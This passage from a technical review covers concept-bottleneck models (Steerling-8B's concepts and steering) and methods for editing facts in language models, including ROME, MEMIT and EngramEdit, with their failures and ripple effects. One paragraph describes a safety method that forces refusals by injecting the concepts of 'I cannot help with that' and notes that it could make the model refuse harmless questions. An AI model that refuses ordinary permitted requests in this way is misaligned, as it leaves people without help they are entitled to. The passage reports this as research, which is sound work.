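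People changed concepts more often when the model had got them wrong. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. In the email task, where a concept such as "time pressure" is partly a matter of opinion, the figures were 22% and 9%. In the sparrow task, people made the right decision 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. In the email task, changing concepts was not associated with better decisions.

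About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Without them, the sparrow group's accuracy rises to 86%, a barely significant improvement over seeing the answer alone ($p = 0.049$). The remaining people may simply have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because excluding such people from the email task brought no comparable improvement.

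The researchers conclude that concepts help most when people find the task hard and can easily check the concepts. Experts are often good at checking concepts but need less help with the decision. The study's participants were not specialists, so it does not show how these two factors would balance. It also tested only corrections to single cases, so it provides no evidence about how well people edit $f$.

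### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

A language model has to write about almost anything, so it needs many more than six concepts. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has tried to put a concept bottleneck in one. Its model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion weights and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, which starts with blank positions in blocks of 64 and fills them in, instead of always writing the next word. All the figures for it below come from Guide Labs.

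Like other language models, Steerling-8B computes a hidden state $h$ at each position, a list of 4,096 numbers from which an output layer scores every possible token. The concept module sits between the two and rewrites the hidden state as a sum:

$$\bar h = \sum_{i} k_i K_i + \sum_{j} u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

Each $k_i$ is a value between 0 and 1 for one of 33,732 known concepts, which had names before training began, and $K_i$ is the direction the model learned for that concept. The $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the corresponding values and directions for 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learned on its own. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, Guide Labs (2026) named some of the unknown concepts afterwards, including one for British spelling and one for typing errors. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is what the concepts don't capture. In the finished model, at most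 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at one position.

The output layer is linear, so the score of a token $y$ is a sum as well:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Here $W_y$ is the output layer's list of weights for that token. If a concept has the value 0.9 and its direction has a dot product of 2 with $W_y$, the concept adds 1.8 to the token's logit. Removing the concept would divide the token's odds, relative to a token the concept doesn't affect, by about 6.

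Other models produced the named concepts. A language model wrote about 500 million tags for 44 million passages of text. Software grouped similar tags, the language model named each group, and further rounds merged near-duplicates. Another model then labelled the whole training text, about 11 billion passages. This was too much work to do by hand, and it is among the largest uses of the label-free approach so far.

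Training minimised four quantities together:

- The language loss is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong tokens.
- The concept loss penalises wrong concept values. The labels cover whole passages, so training combines the values at separate tokens $t$ into the probability that the concept occurs at least once, $1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$. Two tokens at 0.5 give 0.75.
- The reconstruction loss pushes the unknown concepts to account for whatever part of the hidden state the correct known concepts would leave out. This shrinks the remainder.
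- The independence loss penalises overlap between what the known and unknown concepts encode.

To limit leakage, training replaced the model's concept values with the labelled ones before they reached the output layer, every time at first and half the time by the end of the main run. A smaller test model trained without this replacement was equally capable, but its learned directions matched their concepts' names much less well.

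### What the concepts cost in capability

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that were released between 2023 and early 2025 and trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks before the models were trained to follow instructions and on a somewhat different set of six afterwards.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
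|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B scored about 11% below the average of the other models before instruction training and about 26% below it afterwards. The models also differ in data, design and computing power, so these comparisons cannot show how much of the gap comes from the concepts.

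A better test is to train the same model with and without the concept module. Madsen and colleagues did this for many smaller models and concluded that the module makes predictions slightly worse, by an amount that stays the same as models grow. Their trend forecast a prediction error of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual 2.72. The trend is much less certain at larger scales. With unlimited computing power, the estimated remaining error for models with concepts ranges from about 0.1 to 2.5. The result is encouraging for models of Steerling-8B's size but is weak evidence about the much larger ones that companies now sell.

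### Turning a concept up or down

An operator can change the influence of a concept while Steerling-8B is running, without touching the weights, and can undo the change just as easily. To suppress a concept, the software pushes the hidden state away from the concept's direction. It also lowers the score of every token $v$ that the concept favours:

$$\ell_v \;\rightarrow\; \ell_v - s\,\max(0,\; W_v \cdot e_c)$$

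Here $e_c$ is the concept's direction scaled to length 1, and $s$ sets the strength. Without the maximum, the subtraction would raise the score of every token that points away from the concept. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted "academic and commercial publishing" without the maximum, they promoted unrelated words such as "breakpoints".

Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, suppresses a concept more directly by removing its contribution inside the module. The prompt comes from a tenant whose landlord will not return a deposit. Steerling-8B normally continues by discussing lawyers and mediation, and Nguyen switches off the concept "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" to try to stop this.

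In Nguyen's wider evaluation of 100 concepts, adding a concept raised the score for how strongly it appeared in the text from 0.015 to 0.783, but lowered the quality of the writing by 16%. Madsen and colleagues later compared this method with describing the concept in the prompt. Adding the concept directly made it more prominent, but prompting produced much better writing and a higher combined score, 1.156 against 1.020 out of 2. About a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. After they trained the model to respond to such pushes, its combined score rose to 1.148.

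The main figure for suppression comes from a safety test in Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), where suppression and a second method together cut the share of dangerous prompts that drew harmful answers from 80% to 29%. The second method replaces the prompt's concept values with those of the sentence "I cannot help with that". This produces a refusal, but it doesn't correct any of the model's learned knowledge, and it could just as easily make the model refuse a harmless question. Guide Labs reports that the result beat fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, but the fine-tuned model was a version of LLaMA, so the comparison doesn't show how fine-tuning would have worked on Steerling-8B.

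### Whether the named concepts cause the answers

Training a model to display readable concepts may not make it rely on them. The concept loss rewards Steerling-8B for giving the right concept values, but a network could do that and still work out its answers some other way.

The remainder makes this a serious possibility. Because $\varepsilon$ is defined as $h$ minus the concepts, the sum $\bar h$ in the finished model always equals the original hidden state, and would even if the concept directions were random. So the exact split of every score into concepts and a remainder is no evidence that the concepts matter. Editing a concept has an effect only if the remainder keeps its old value, because a recalculated remainder would cancel the edit.

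In reply, Guide Labs reported in *Steerling-8B* (2026) that concepts supply over 84% of the total contribution to token scores, and that removing the remainder from the trained model makes little difference on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the output layer relies on the concept module. But the 84% includes both known and unknown concepts, and three-quarters of the concepts had no name during training.

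The remainder mattered more in another test. When Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without one, its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, dropped from about 36% to about 31%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly half its gain over chance, and they kept the remainder for this reason. The two results are compatible, because a large model may come to need the remainder less by the end of its training. Still, nobody has yet shown a strong language model that learns through named concepts alone.

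Leakage is harder to rule out. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the language loss can cause concept values to encode more than their labels. Substituting labelled values guards against this, but they phased it out over the last 150 billion tokens so that the model would adapt to its own values. None of their four interpretability measures directly tests for extra information in a known concept. The measures cover the accuracy of the concept values, the overlap between known and unknown concepts, the share of the output that comes from concepts, and the match between each direction and its name. The overlap measure also rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training. When concepts overlap, suppressing a known one may leave the same information in an unknown one.

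Successful steering shows that the control works when an operator uses it, but not that the same concept was behind an ordinary answer, because the model was specifically trained to register an injected concept and produce matching words. Even if the concept was behind the answer, the concept module can't show why the network made it active, because the module comes after 32 layers of ordinary network. It can only show, for example, that a legal concept raised the score of "attorney". Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the whole model is understandable. They do claim an advantage over tools such as sparse autoencoders, which look for readable parts in a network after training, because the model's output layer uses the named concepts by design.

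In a small study, annotators saw lists of words typical of the passages under each concept and rated how well different names fitted. Names from the language model averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or less for decoys. The ratings show that the names suit the text they came from, but not that an expert could use them to predict the model's behaviour, as the *readable* condition requires.

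Most of the named concepts are also topics, which limits what an expert can correct. A doctor could turn a concept for drug interactions up or down to make Steerling-8B write more or less about them. But the doctor couldn't use that concept to teach the model that clarithromycin is dangerous with simvastatin, because that is a claim about how two drugs are related rather than a topic.

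## Changing single facts inside a language model's weights

Knowledge editing methods change some of an ordinary language model's weights to make it give a new answer to one factual question. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle", and replace the object. Ordinary language models have no named concepts, but the person who wants the change can supply these parts in words, and an algorithm determines which weights to change.

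### A layer that works as a memory

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the feed-forward network as a sum, here slightly simplified:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i \phi(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i + b$$

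Here $x$ is the list of numbers that the network receives at one position in the text. The keys $k_i$ come from the network's first weight matrix and the values $v_i$ from its second. The function $\phi$ turns the match between $x$ and a key into a strength, and $b$ is a constant. When $x$ closely matches a key, the network adds a large amount of that key's value to its output. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that each key responds to a pattern in the text and that its value makes the tokens that tend to follow that pattern more likely.

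Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) on a variant of this idea. ROME treats the whole second matrix, $W$, as the memory. A key $k$ is the full set of activations that enter $W$, and its value is the result, $Wk$. One matrix can hold many such pairs, as long as $Wk$ is close to the right value for each key. No pair has its own row, so different facts depend on the same weights.

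### How ROME changes a fact

To choose a layer for ROME to edit, Meng and colleagues ran each prompt through the model three times. In the first run, the model received "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicted "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", which usually made the prediction wrong. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its value from the first run, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

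Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, raised it by 8.7 points. Restoring only a feed-forward output at that token raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

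The second step computes the key $k_*$, which stands for the subject. ROME places short random texts in front of the subject's name, runs the model on each, and averages the activations that enter $W$ at the name's last token.

The third step finds the value $v_*$, which represents the new fact. Without yet changing any weights, ROME adjusts the layer's output by the same kind of optimisation that training uses, until the model completes the prompt with the new object. A penalty discourages outputs that would change how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower.

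The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the layer currently gives. The matrix $C$ summarises how the layer's keys vary, and ROME estimates it once from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the change along directions that other keys use heavily. The whole update is a rank-one matrix, meaning one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

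A tiny invented case shows the formula at work. Suppose that keys and values have only two numbers each. The first number of a value favours "Seattle" and the second favours "Paris". The key for the Space Needle is $(1, 0)$. The key for Pike Place Market, another Seattle landmark, is $(1, 1)$. The layer currently gives both of them the value $(2, 0)$, so both are in Seattle:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

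To move the Space Needle to Paris, the editor wants $v_* = (0, 2)$. The gap is $(-2, 2)$ and the bottom of the fraction is 1, so $\Lambda = (-2, 2)$ and

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 2 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Space Needle now gives $(0, 2)$, which is Paris, and the market still gives $(2, 0)$, which is Seattle. Without $C$, the new matrix would have had the rows $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$, and the market would have given Paris too. The formula keeps the market's output exactly the same here because there are only two keys. A real layer handles far more keys than it has dimensions, so the formula can only keep the changes to other outputs small. Even in this two-key example, the edit changed all four numbers in the matrix.

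Meng and colleagues also changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The edited model then wrote that Curie worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine, while its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change. They warn that an edited model will guess plausible new facts that have no basis. Their edits also work in only one direction. After an edit changing the Space Needle's city, the model still completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" as before. A doctor who corrected the model about simvastatin would need a second edit for questions that start from clarithromycin. Other answers that should follow from the correction (ripple effects) may not change either.

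### The usual measures and the methods that followed

Researchers usually report three scores:

- Edit success is the share of edited prompts for which the model now prefers the new answer.
- Paraphrase generalisation is the same share for prompts that express the fact in other words.
- Locality is the share of prompts about other subjects for which the model still gives the right or original answer.

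Meng and colleagues built a test set called CounterFact with 21,919 false statements, such as the one about Curie. False statements are useful because the model is unlikely to favour them before the edit. When ROME edited one fact at a time in GPT-2 XL, it scored 100% for edit success, 96.4% for paraphrases and 75.4% for locality, close to the unedited model's 78.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also scored 100% for edit success, but only 40.4% for locality.

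Several later methods tried to address ROME's limits and are now used mainly for comparison. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) describes three. MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers and can insert many facts at once. GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged and stores each edit in a separate cache of keys and values. WISE stores edited knowledge in a side memory and uses a router to choose between that memory and the original weights.

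AlphaEdit restricts each change to the null space of a set of keys whose outputs the edit should preserve. The null space contains the directions in which $W$ can change without affecting its outputs for those keys. In the small example, the null space of the market's key $(1, 1)$ consists of all multiples of $(1, -1)$, which is the direction that $C$ happened to give. AlphaEdit imposes this restriction explicitly instead of relying on $C$.

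### Where a fact sits and where an edit works

ROME's success does not confirm that its inventors found where the model stores facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared where facts seemed to be stored with where edits worked, fact by fact, for 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The noise-and-restore method placed many of the facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, but edits to those facts still worked. ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the greatest possible change in probability at every layer they tried except the last.

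The correlation between edit success and the strength of the trace at the edited layer was near zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for this model. It should have been positive if edits worked best where facts are stored. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the trace for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

A successful edit does not show where the model stored the old fact. ROME changes one layer and leaves the others as they were, including any that contributed to the old answer. An engineer therefore can't treat a successful edit as proof that an outdated dosage is gone from a model.

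### Questions that the tests left out

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether editing could correct mistakes that models really make. They collected 19,249 ordinary questions, edited each model on the ones it had answered wrongly, and asked those questions again. With one edit at a time, six methods averaged 38.5% accuracy on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, whereas such methods score about 96% on the usual tests.

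Most of the difference came from how the usual tests work. They give the model the correct beginning of the answer before it predicts each next token, so an early mistake cannot lead to others. For the question of whom Grete Stern married, for example, the model is given "Horacio" before it predicts "Coppola", even if it got the first name wrong. The tests also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues found that on a Llama 3 model, ROME scored 95.4% with this cutoff and 47.8% when the model stopped by itself. Without the cutoff, an edited model would often give the right answer and then repeat it or add something false.

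*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether edited models had learned the meaning of the new fact. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but not give "English" after "is not". The researchers applied 2,000 edits with each of nine methods. A Llama 3 model edited with MEMIT on CounterFact facts gave the new answer 98.2% of the time after "is" and 69.4% after "is not". With AlphaEdit, the figures were 95.6% and 73.1%.

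The failure was smaller on one of the four datasets, where the models gave the new answer after "is not" at most 8.2% of the time. Even there, models edited with "is not English" often answered "English" to the positive prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that the methods mostly tie a name to a word, and that the words between them have little effect.

They also asked a Qwen 2.5 model to judge statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" as true or false. For the CounterFact edits, accuracy was between 27% and 37%, depending on the method, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Edit success for the same edits was between 65% and 94%. The low accuracy matters because a doctor is at least as likely to ask a model to check a statement about a drug as to ask it to finish one.

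Doctors would also want to correct several facts about one drug, which ROME and MEMIT handle poorly because their keys depend on the subject alone. Every fact about simvastatin has nearly the same key but needs a different value. MEMIT-Merge solves this by finding a single value that suits all the new facts. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found that models edited in this way recall the facts as statements but often fail when someone asks a question or gives an instruction.

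They explain the failure with two distances. The first is how far the layer's output can move from the chosen value before the model stops giving the new answer. This limit averaged 92.9 for facts edited separately but only 23.3 for several facts about one subject. The second is how far a change of wording moves the output, which averaged 26.1, more than the 23.3 limit.

Part of the second distance comes from $C$, because multiplying by its inverse can magnify small differences between prompts. When the researchers left $C$ out, the distance fell to 17.4, which is within the limit. They argue that omitting $C$ is safe because the keys of different subjects are nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.04 in their example. The two keys in the small example above have a cosine of 0.71, which is why $C$ mattered so much there.

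### After a thousand edits

A model in use would need many corrections over its lifetime, and each edit changes weights that earlier edits rely on. Yang and colleagues tested six editing methods by applying 1,000 edits, one after another, to each of three models. After simple fine-tuning, the models answered an average of 40.5% of the edited questions correctly. The other five methods averaged 9.3%. One of these, GRACE, left unrelated answers unchanged, but the models answered only about 2% of the edited questions correctly.

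Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, found that the standard scores can miss the destruction of a model. In September 2026, Anand reported tests with 1,000 edits on two models with about 7 billion weights each. Three of the five combinations of model and method fell to about 25% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four answers to each question, so 25% is what guessing would score:

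| Model and method | MMLU after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, no edits | 62.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, MEMIT | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, AlphaEdit | 27.5% |
| Mistral, MEMIT | 24.3% |
| Mistral, fine-tuning with strong settings | 21.3% |

Edit success was 100% throughout, and locality looked normal. A model can pass the usual test of edit success without being able to do much else, because the test only compares the probabilities of two given answers. The result may somewhat understate how well MEMIT and AlphaEdit perform, because Anand estimated $C$ from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000.

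Editing can also make a model worse at answering from conflicting documents, even when its general knowledge is intact. Anand gave models a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one for each question, and asked only about facts that nobody had edited. The unedited Qwen model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly. That fell to 45.4% after 1,000 MEMIT edits and to 47.1% after 1,000 edits by gentle fine-tuning, although the fine-tuned model's MMLU score had not changed. Ordinary use would be easier, because every question in the test came with misleading material. But a hospital that edits a model's weights and also lets it consult an external store could find that the edits make the model worse at using the store.

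Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, offer an explanation for such collapses. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple mappings, each of which reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here $v_i$ is the input direction, $u_i$ is the output direction and $\sigma_i$ is the strength. Much of the model's performance depends on the strongest mappings. When the researchers rebuilt a Llama 3 model's matrices from only the strongest mappings, which made up 5% of the total strength, the model kept about 63% of its performance on general language tasks. They then applied 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds. The model's performance held up for about ten rounds but had almost completely collapsed by the last, as the strongest directions turned nearly 90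 degrees from where they began.

The researchers' remedy, REVIVE, removes from each edit any part that reads or writes one of the strongest directions. It can be added to existing methods such as MEMIT, whose edit success on a Llama 3 model with REVIVE was still 83.5% after 10,000 edits from ZsRE, a standard set of factual questions. The researchers also report results for up to 20,000 edits.

Other methods from 2026 also keep working over more edits. In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) show that the performance of earlier methods declines after about 5,000 edits in a sequence of 20,000. HiEdit trains a small network to choose which layers to change for each fact, and improves on a strong earlier method by 8.5% on average while changing half as many layers. This does not conflict with the finding of Hase and colleagues, because HiEdit learns its choice of layers from how well edits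 work, not from tracing where a fact is stored.

Jung and colleagues retrain the model on old edits alongside new ones, and also train it to keep preferring good answers when given unrelated prompts. They scored answers that models wrote without help, as Yang and colleagues recommend. With their method, a Llama 3.1 model recalled 83% of its edited facts, compared with 60% with AlphaEdit. It kept its original answers to only 38% of unrelated questions, compared with 21% with AlphaEdit. Collapse is therefore no longer inevitable, but an expert still could not count on an edit to leave other knowledge unchanged. All these experiments used models with about 8 billion weights or fewer, far smaller than today's leading systems.

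### Editing a lookup table instead

Some newer models keep part of their knowledge in a table outside the dense matrices. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) describes one such design, DeepSeek's Engram. At each position, the model converts the last two or three tokens to an index and fetches the matching table entries. A gate then controls how much of the fetched content is mixed into the network's own computation. Because the same short run of tokens always fetches the same entries, an engineer can tell in advance which ones a given sentence will use.

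Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, change facts by editing only such a table. Their method first asks the model to express the fact in several ways. Like ROME, it then finds a change to the model's internal numbers that produces the new answer. Finally, it divides this change among the table entries that the different wordings fetch, by choosing the updates $u_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_p \Big\| \sum_j A_{pj}\,u_j - b_p \Big\|^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \|u_j\|^2$$

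Here $b_p$ is the change that wording $p$ needs, and $A_{pj}$ is 1 if that wording fetches entry $j$ and 0 otherwise. The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for short or common runs of words, because many unrelated sentences contain them. Suppose a wording needs a change of 12 and fetches two entries. The entry for the common phrase "with simvastatin" has a penalty of 1, and the entry for the rare phrase "clarithromycin with simvastatin" has a penalty of 0.1. The best solution changes the common entry by 1 and the rare one by 10.

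The table gives results after 2,000 edits from CounterFact, all on a single model, LongCat-Flash-Lite.

| Method | Edit success | Paraphrases | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| MoEEdit, which edits dense weights | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| Simple fine-tuning of table entries | 99.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% |
| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

Fine-tuning the subject's table entries preserved answers to unrelated questions just as well as EngramEdit did, so that benefit seems to come from where the edit is made. EngramEdit does better on paraphrases because it uses extra wordings and solves for all of them together. After 5,000 edits, the model retained more than 96% of its average score on six general tasks. Edits still affected some unrelated questions through shared entries. More than 92% of the new errors on unrelated questions occurred when the question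 fetched an entry that EngramEdit had changed.

In November 2026, Kim's *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write as Code* presented a small model that also draws on large tables of word statistics, which were filled in by a program that another language model wrote. Kim found that writing new facts into these tables failed, because the last few tokens before an answer usually belong to the question's standard wording rather than its subject. Kim instead added a separate edit layer on top of the model. This layer stores each fact as a record with three parts: the subject's name, the answer, and a key, which is the model's internal state at the point where the answer should begin.

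A record takes effect only if the subject's exact name appears in the last 64 tokens and the cosine similarity between the model's current state and the key is at least 0.93. The edit layer then raises the score of the answer's first token to 1.5 above that of the highest-scoring token, which makes it about 4.5 times as likely as that token. It does the same for each remaining token of the answer.

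After 10,000 edits, the model answered 99.9% of the edited questions and 97.4% of their paraphrases correctly, and gave the same answers as before to 98.2% of unrelated questions. Adding a fact took 12 milliseconds. When the same model was fine-tuned instead, it recalled at most 36.3% of the edits, and its ability to predict ordinary text was ruined. Kim's network has only about 103 million weights, so these figures are not directly comparable with EngramEdit's.

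### What an expert can read after an edit

The doctor can read the request for an edit, which is a short statement about simvastatin. ROME or MEMIT stores the edit as a small change to a very large number of weights, and nobody can read the statement in them. A hospital could keep a list of its requests with dates and authors, but the model would not use the list. Specialists can recover a little from the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of a ROME update may reveal which layer someone edited and what kind of relation they changed. This could help an investigator who suspects tampering, but it would not let a doctor predict the model's answers.

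Dense weights hold learned knowledge, and the model uses the edited weights, at least when a question resembles the edited prompt. The weights are only partly editable, because the doctor can choose the new content but can't pick out the old fact, and other facts may change as well. Engineers can undo the latest edit exactly by subtracting it. Subtracting an earlier edit is less safe, because the method calculated every later edit with that one in place.

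EngramEdit gives better evidence that the model uses the edited entries, and a better way to undo a change. When Cai and colleagues switched off only the updates for one fact, the model lost that fact almost as completely as when they switched off every update. Switching off the same number of unrelated updates made no difference. But the entries are still lists of numbers shared by many sentences, so a doctor can't read them any more easily than dense weights.

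Kim's records are closer to being readable and editable. A person can inspect, delete or replace a record, and its subject and answer are in plain words. The key is not in plain words, so a doctor cannot tell from the record exactly which questions will trigger it. A question that uses only the brand name Zocor would not trigger a record for simvastatin, because the question has to contain the exact name "simvastatin". The records also don't meet the *learned* condition, because although the model computes the key, the fact comes from whoever wrote the record, as it would in an encyclopedia.

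## What else must change when one fact is changed

Suppose a store or a model has Anna Berg as the chief executive of Northfield, an invented pump maker, and someone changes that to David Osei, who used to run Calder Valves. Several other answers rely on this fact. Which of them should change depends on whether Northfield appointed Osei last week or the old record was wrong and Berg never had the job.

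| Question | Northfield replaced Berg last week | The record was always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the company that makes Northfield's pumps? | Changes to Osei | Changes to Osei |
| Where did Northfield's chief executive study? | Changes to Osei's university | Changes to Osei's university |
| Where is Northfield's head office? | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Where was Berg born? | Stays the same | Stays the same |
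| Who ran Northfield in 2020? | Stays Berg | Not Berg, otherwise undetermined |
| Is Berg on Northfield's board? | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Who runs Calder Valves? | Undetermined | Undetermined |

The edit request is the same in both columns: Northfield, chief executive, Osei. It gives no date, reason or source, so it isn't enough to determine what else must change. It is even consistent with Osei joining Berg as joint chief executive, in which case Berg's name should stay.

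An edit's ripple effects are the other changes that follow logically from it. Some papers, including *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026), use the same phrase for unintended damage to other facts, which is a failure of locality.

### Rational revision and recorded reasons

Philosophers and logicians studied this problem long before language models existed. The best-known theory is AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It describes an agent whose beliefs are a set of sentences, $K$, that already includes everything that follows from them. When the agent learns a new sentence $p$, the revised set has to meet several postulates:

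- It contains $p$.
- It is consistent, unless $p$ contradicts itself.
- It still includes everything that follows from it.
- It contains nothing that the old beliefs and $p$ together do not imply.
- If $p$ contradicts none of the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all.
- Logically equivalent sentences lead to the same revision.

Two further postulates cover sentences joined by "and". An agent can meet the postulates by first giving up enough to stop believing that $p$ is false, and then adding $p$ with its consequences:

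$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

In the Northfield case, the old beliefs imply that Osei is not chief executive, because Berg is and the company has only one. The agent could give up either of these beliefs and still satisfy the postulates. To choose between them, it also needs a ranking of how firmly it holds each belief. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) note in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that philosophers have proposed many standards for this choice and agreed on none.

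Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, record why a program holds each belief. Suppose the program concluded that Berg is on the board because Berg is chief executive and the chief executive always has a seat. The system stores those two premises as the justification. When Berg stops being chief executive, the system withdraws the conclusion unless it has another justification, such as a list of directors in the annual report. AGM keeps no such record, so an agent that follows it may keep believing that Berg is on the board with no remaining reason. When two beliefs conflict, a truth maintenance system can also trace both back to the assumptions behind them, but something else must decide which assumption to drop.

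AGM needs a definite set of consistent sentences, but a language model may accept a fact in one wording and reject it in another. Truth maintenance needs a justification for every conclusion. MYCIN could have supplied these justifications because each of its conclusions came from a particular rule, but a neural network's weights combine the effects of all its training and contain no record of which answers depend on which others.

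### How far an edit spreads through a model

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test called RippleEdits from 4,000 edits to facts in Wikidata, a public database. They wrote logical rules for 54 relations by hand. If an edit changes someone's mother, for example, the rules work out the new siblings. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions, all within two steps of the edited fact. Four kinds of question check whether the right things change:

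- Logical generalisation covers facts that follow by a rule, such as the siblings.
- One kind of composition continues from the new answer, as in "Where did Northfield's chief executive study?"
- The other kind leads up to the edited subject, as in "Who runs the company that makes this pump?"
- Aliasing uses another name for the subject.

The other two kinds check that the subject's unrelated facts stay the same, and that adding one item to a list, such as a new sibling, doesn't remove the rest.

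Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, editing methods such as ROME averaged 38% to 66% accuracy. When ROME failed on a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of cases. It avoided answering in 45% and produced something else wrong or irrelevant in 34.5%.

Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better. On LLaMA, it beat ROME by 29 percentage points. But even with this method, GPT-3 got only 31% of the logical generalisations right for well-known subjects. It declined to answer about half of a sample of these questions.

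Newer editing methods still miss most of the logical consequences of an edit. In *SUIT* (2025), which tested 100 edits to well-known subjects, AlphaEdit got 21.0% of the logical generalisations right and the new method, SUIT, got 25.7%. Both scored 100% on aliases and 0% on questions that lead up to the edited subject.

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, the methods made 62.5% of the changes that should have followed from an edit, but broke 64.7% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same. The researchers' own method, JNO, plans all the changes around an edit together and rejects the edit if the plan seems unlikely to produce the intended answers. On a Llama 3 model, JNO got 72.1% of the logical generalisations right, compared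 with 63.1% for the next best method. In this comparison, however, every method received a list of related facts in advance, so the scores only show how well the methods write already identified consequences into a model.

*MQuAKE* (2023) tests longer chains of facts. If Rishi Sunak becomes the British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should change too. In its tests, models edited with the methods of the time could usually recall the new fact but did very badly on questions like this one.

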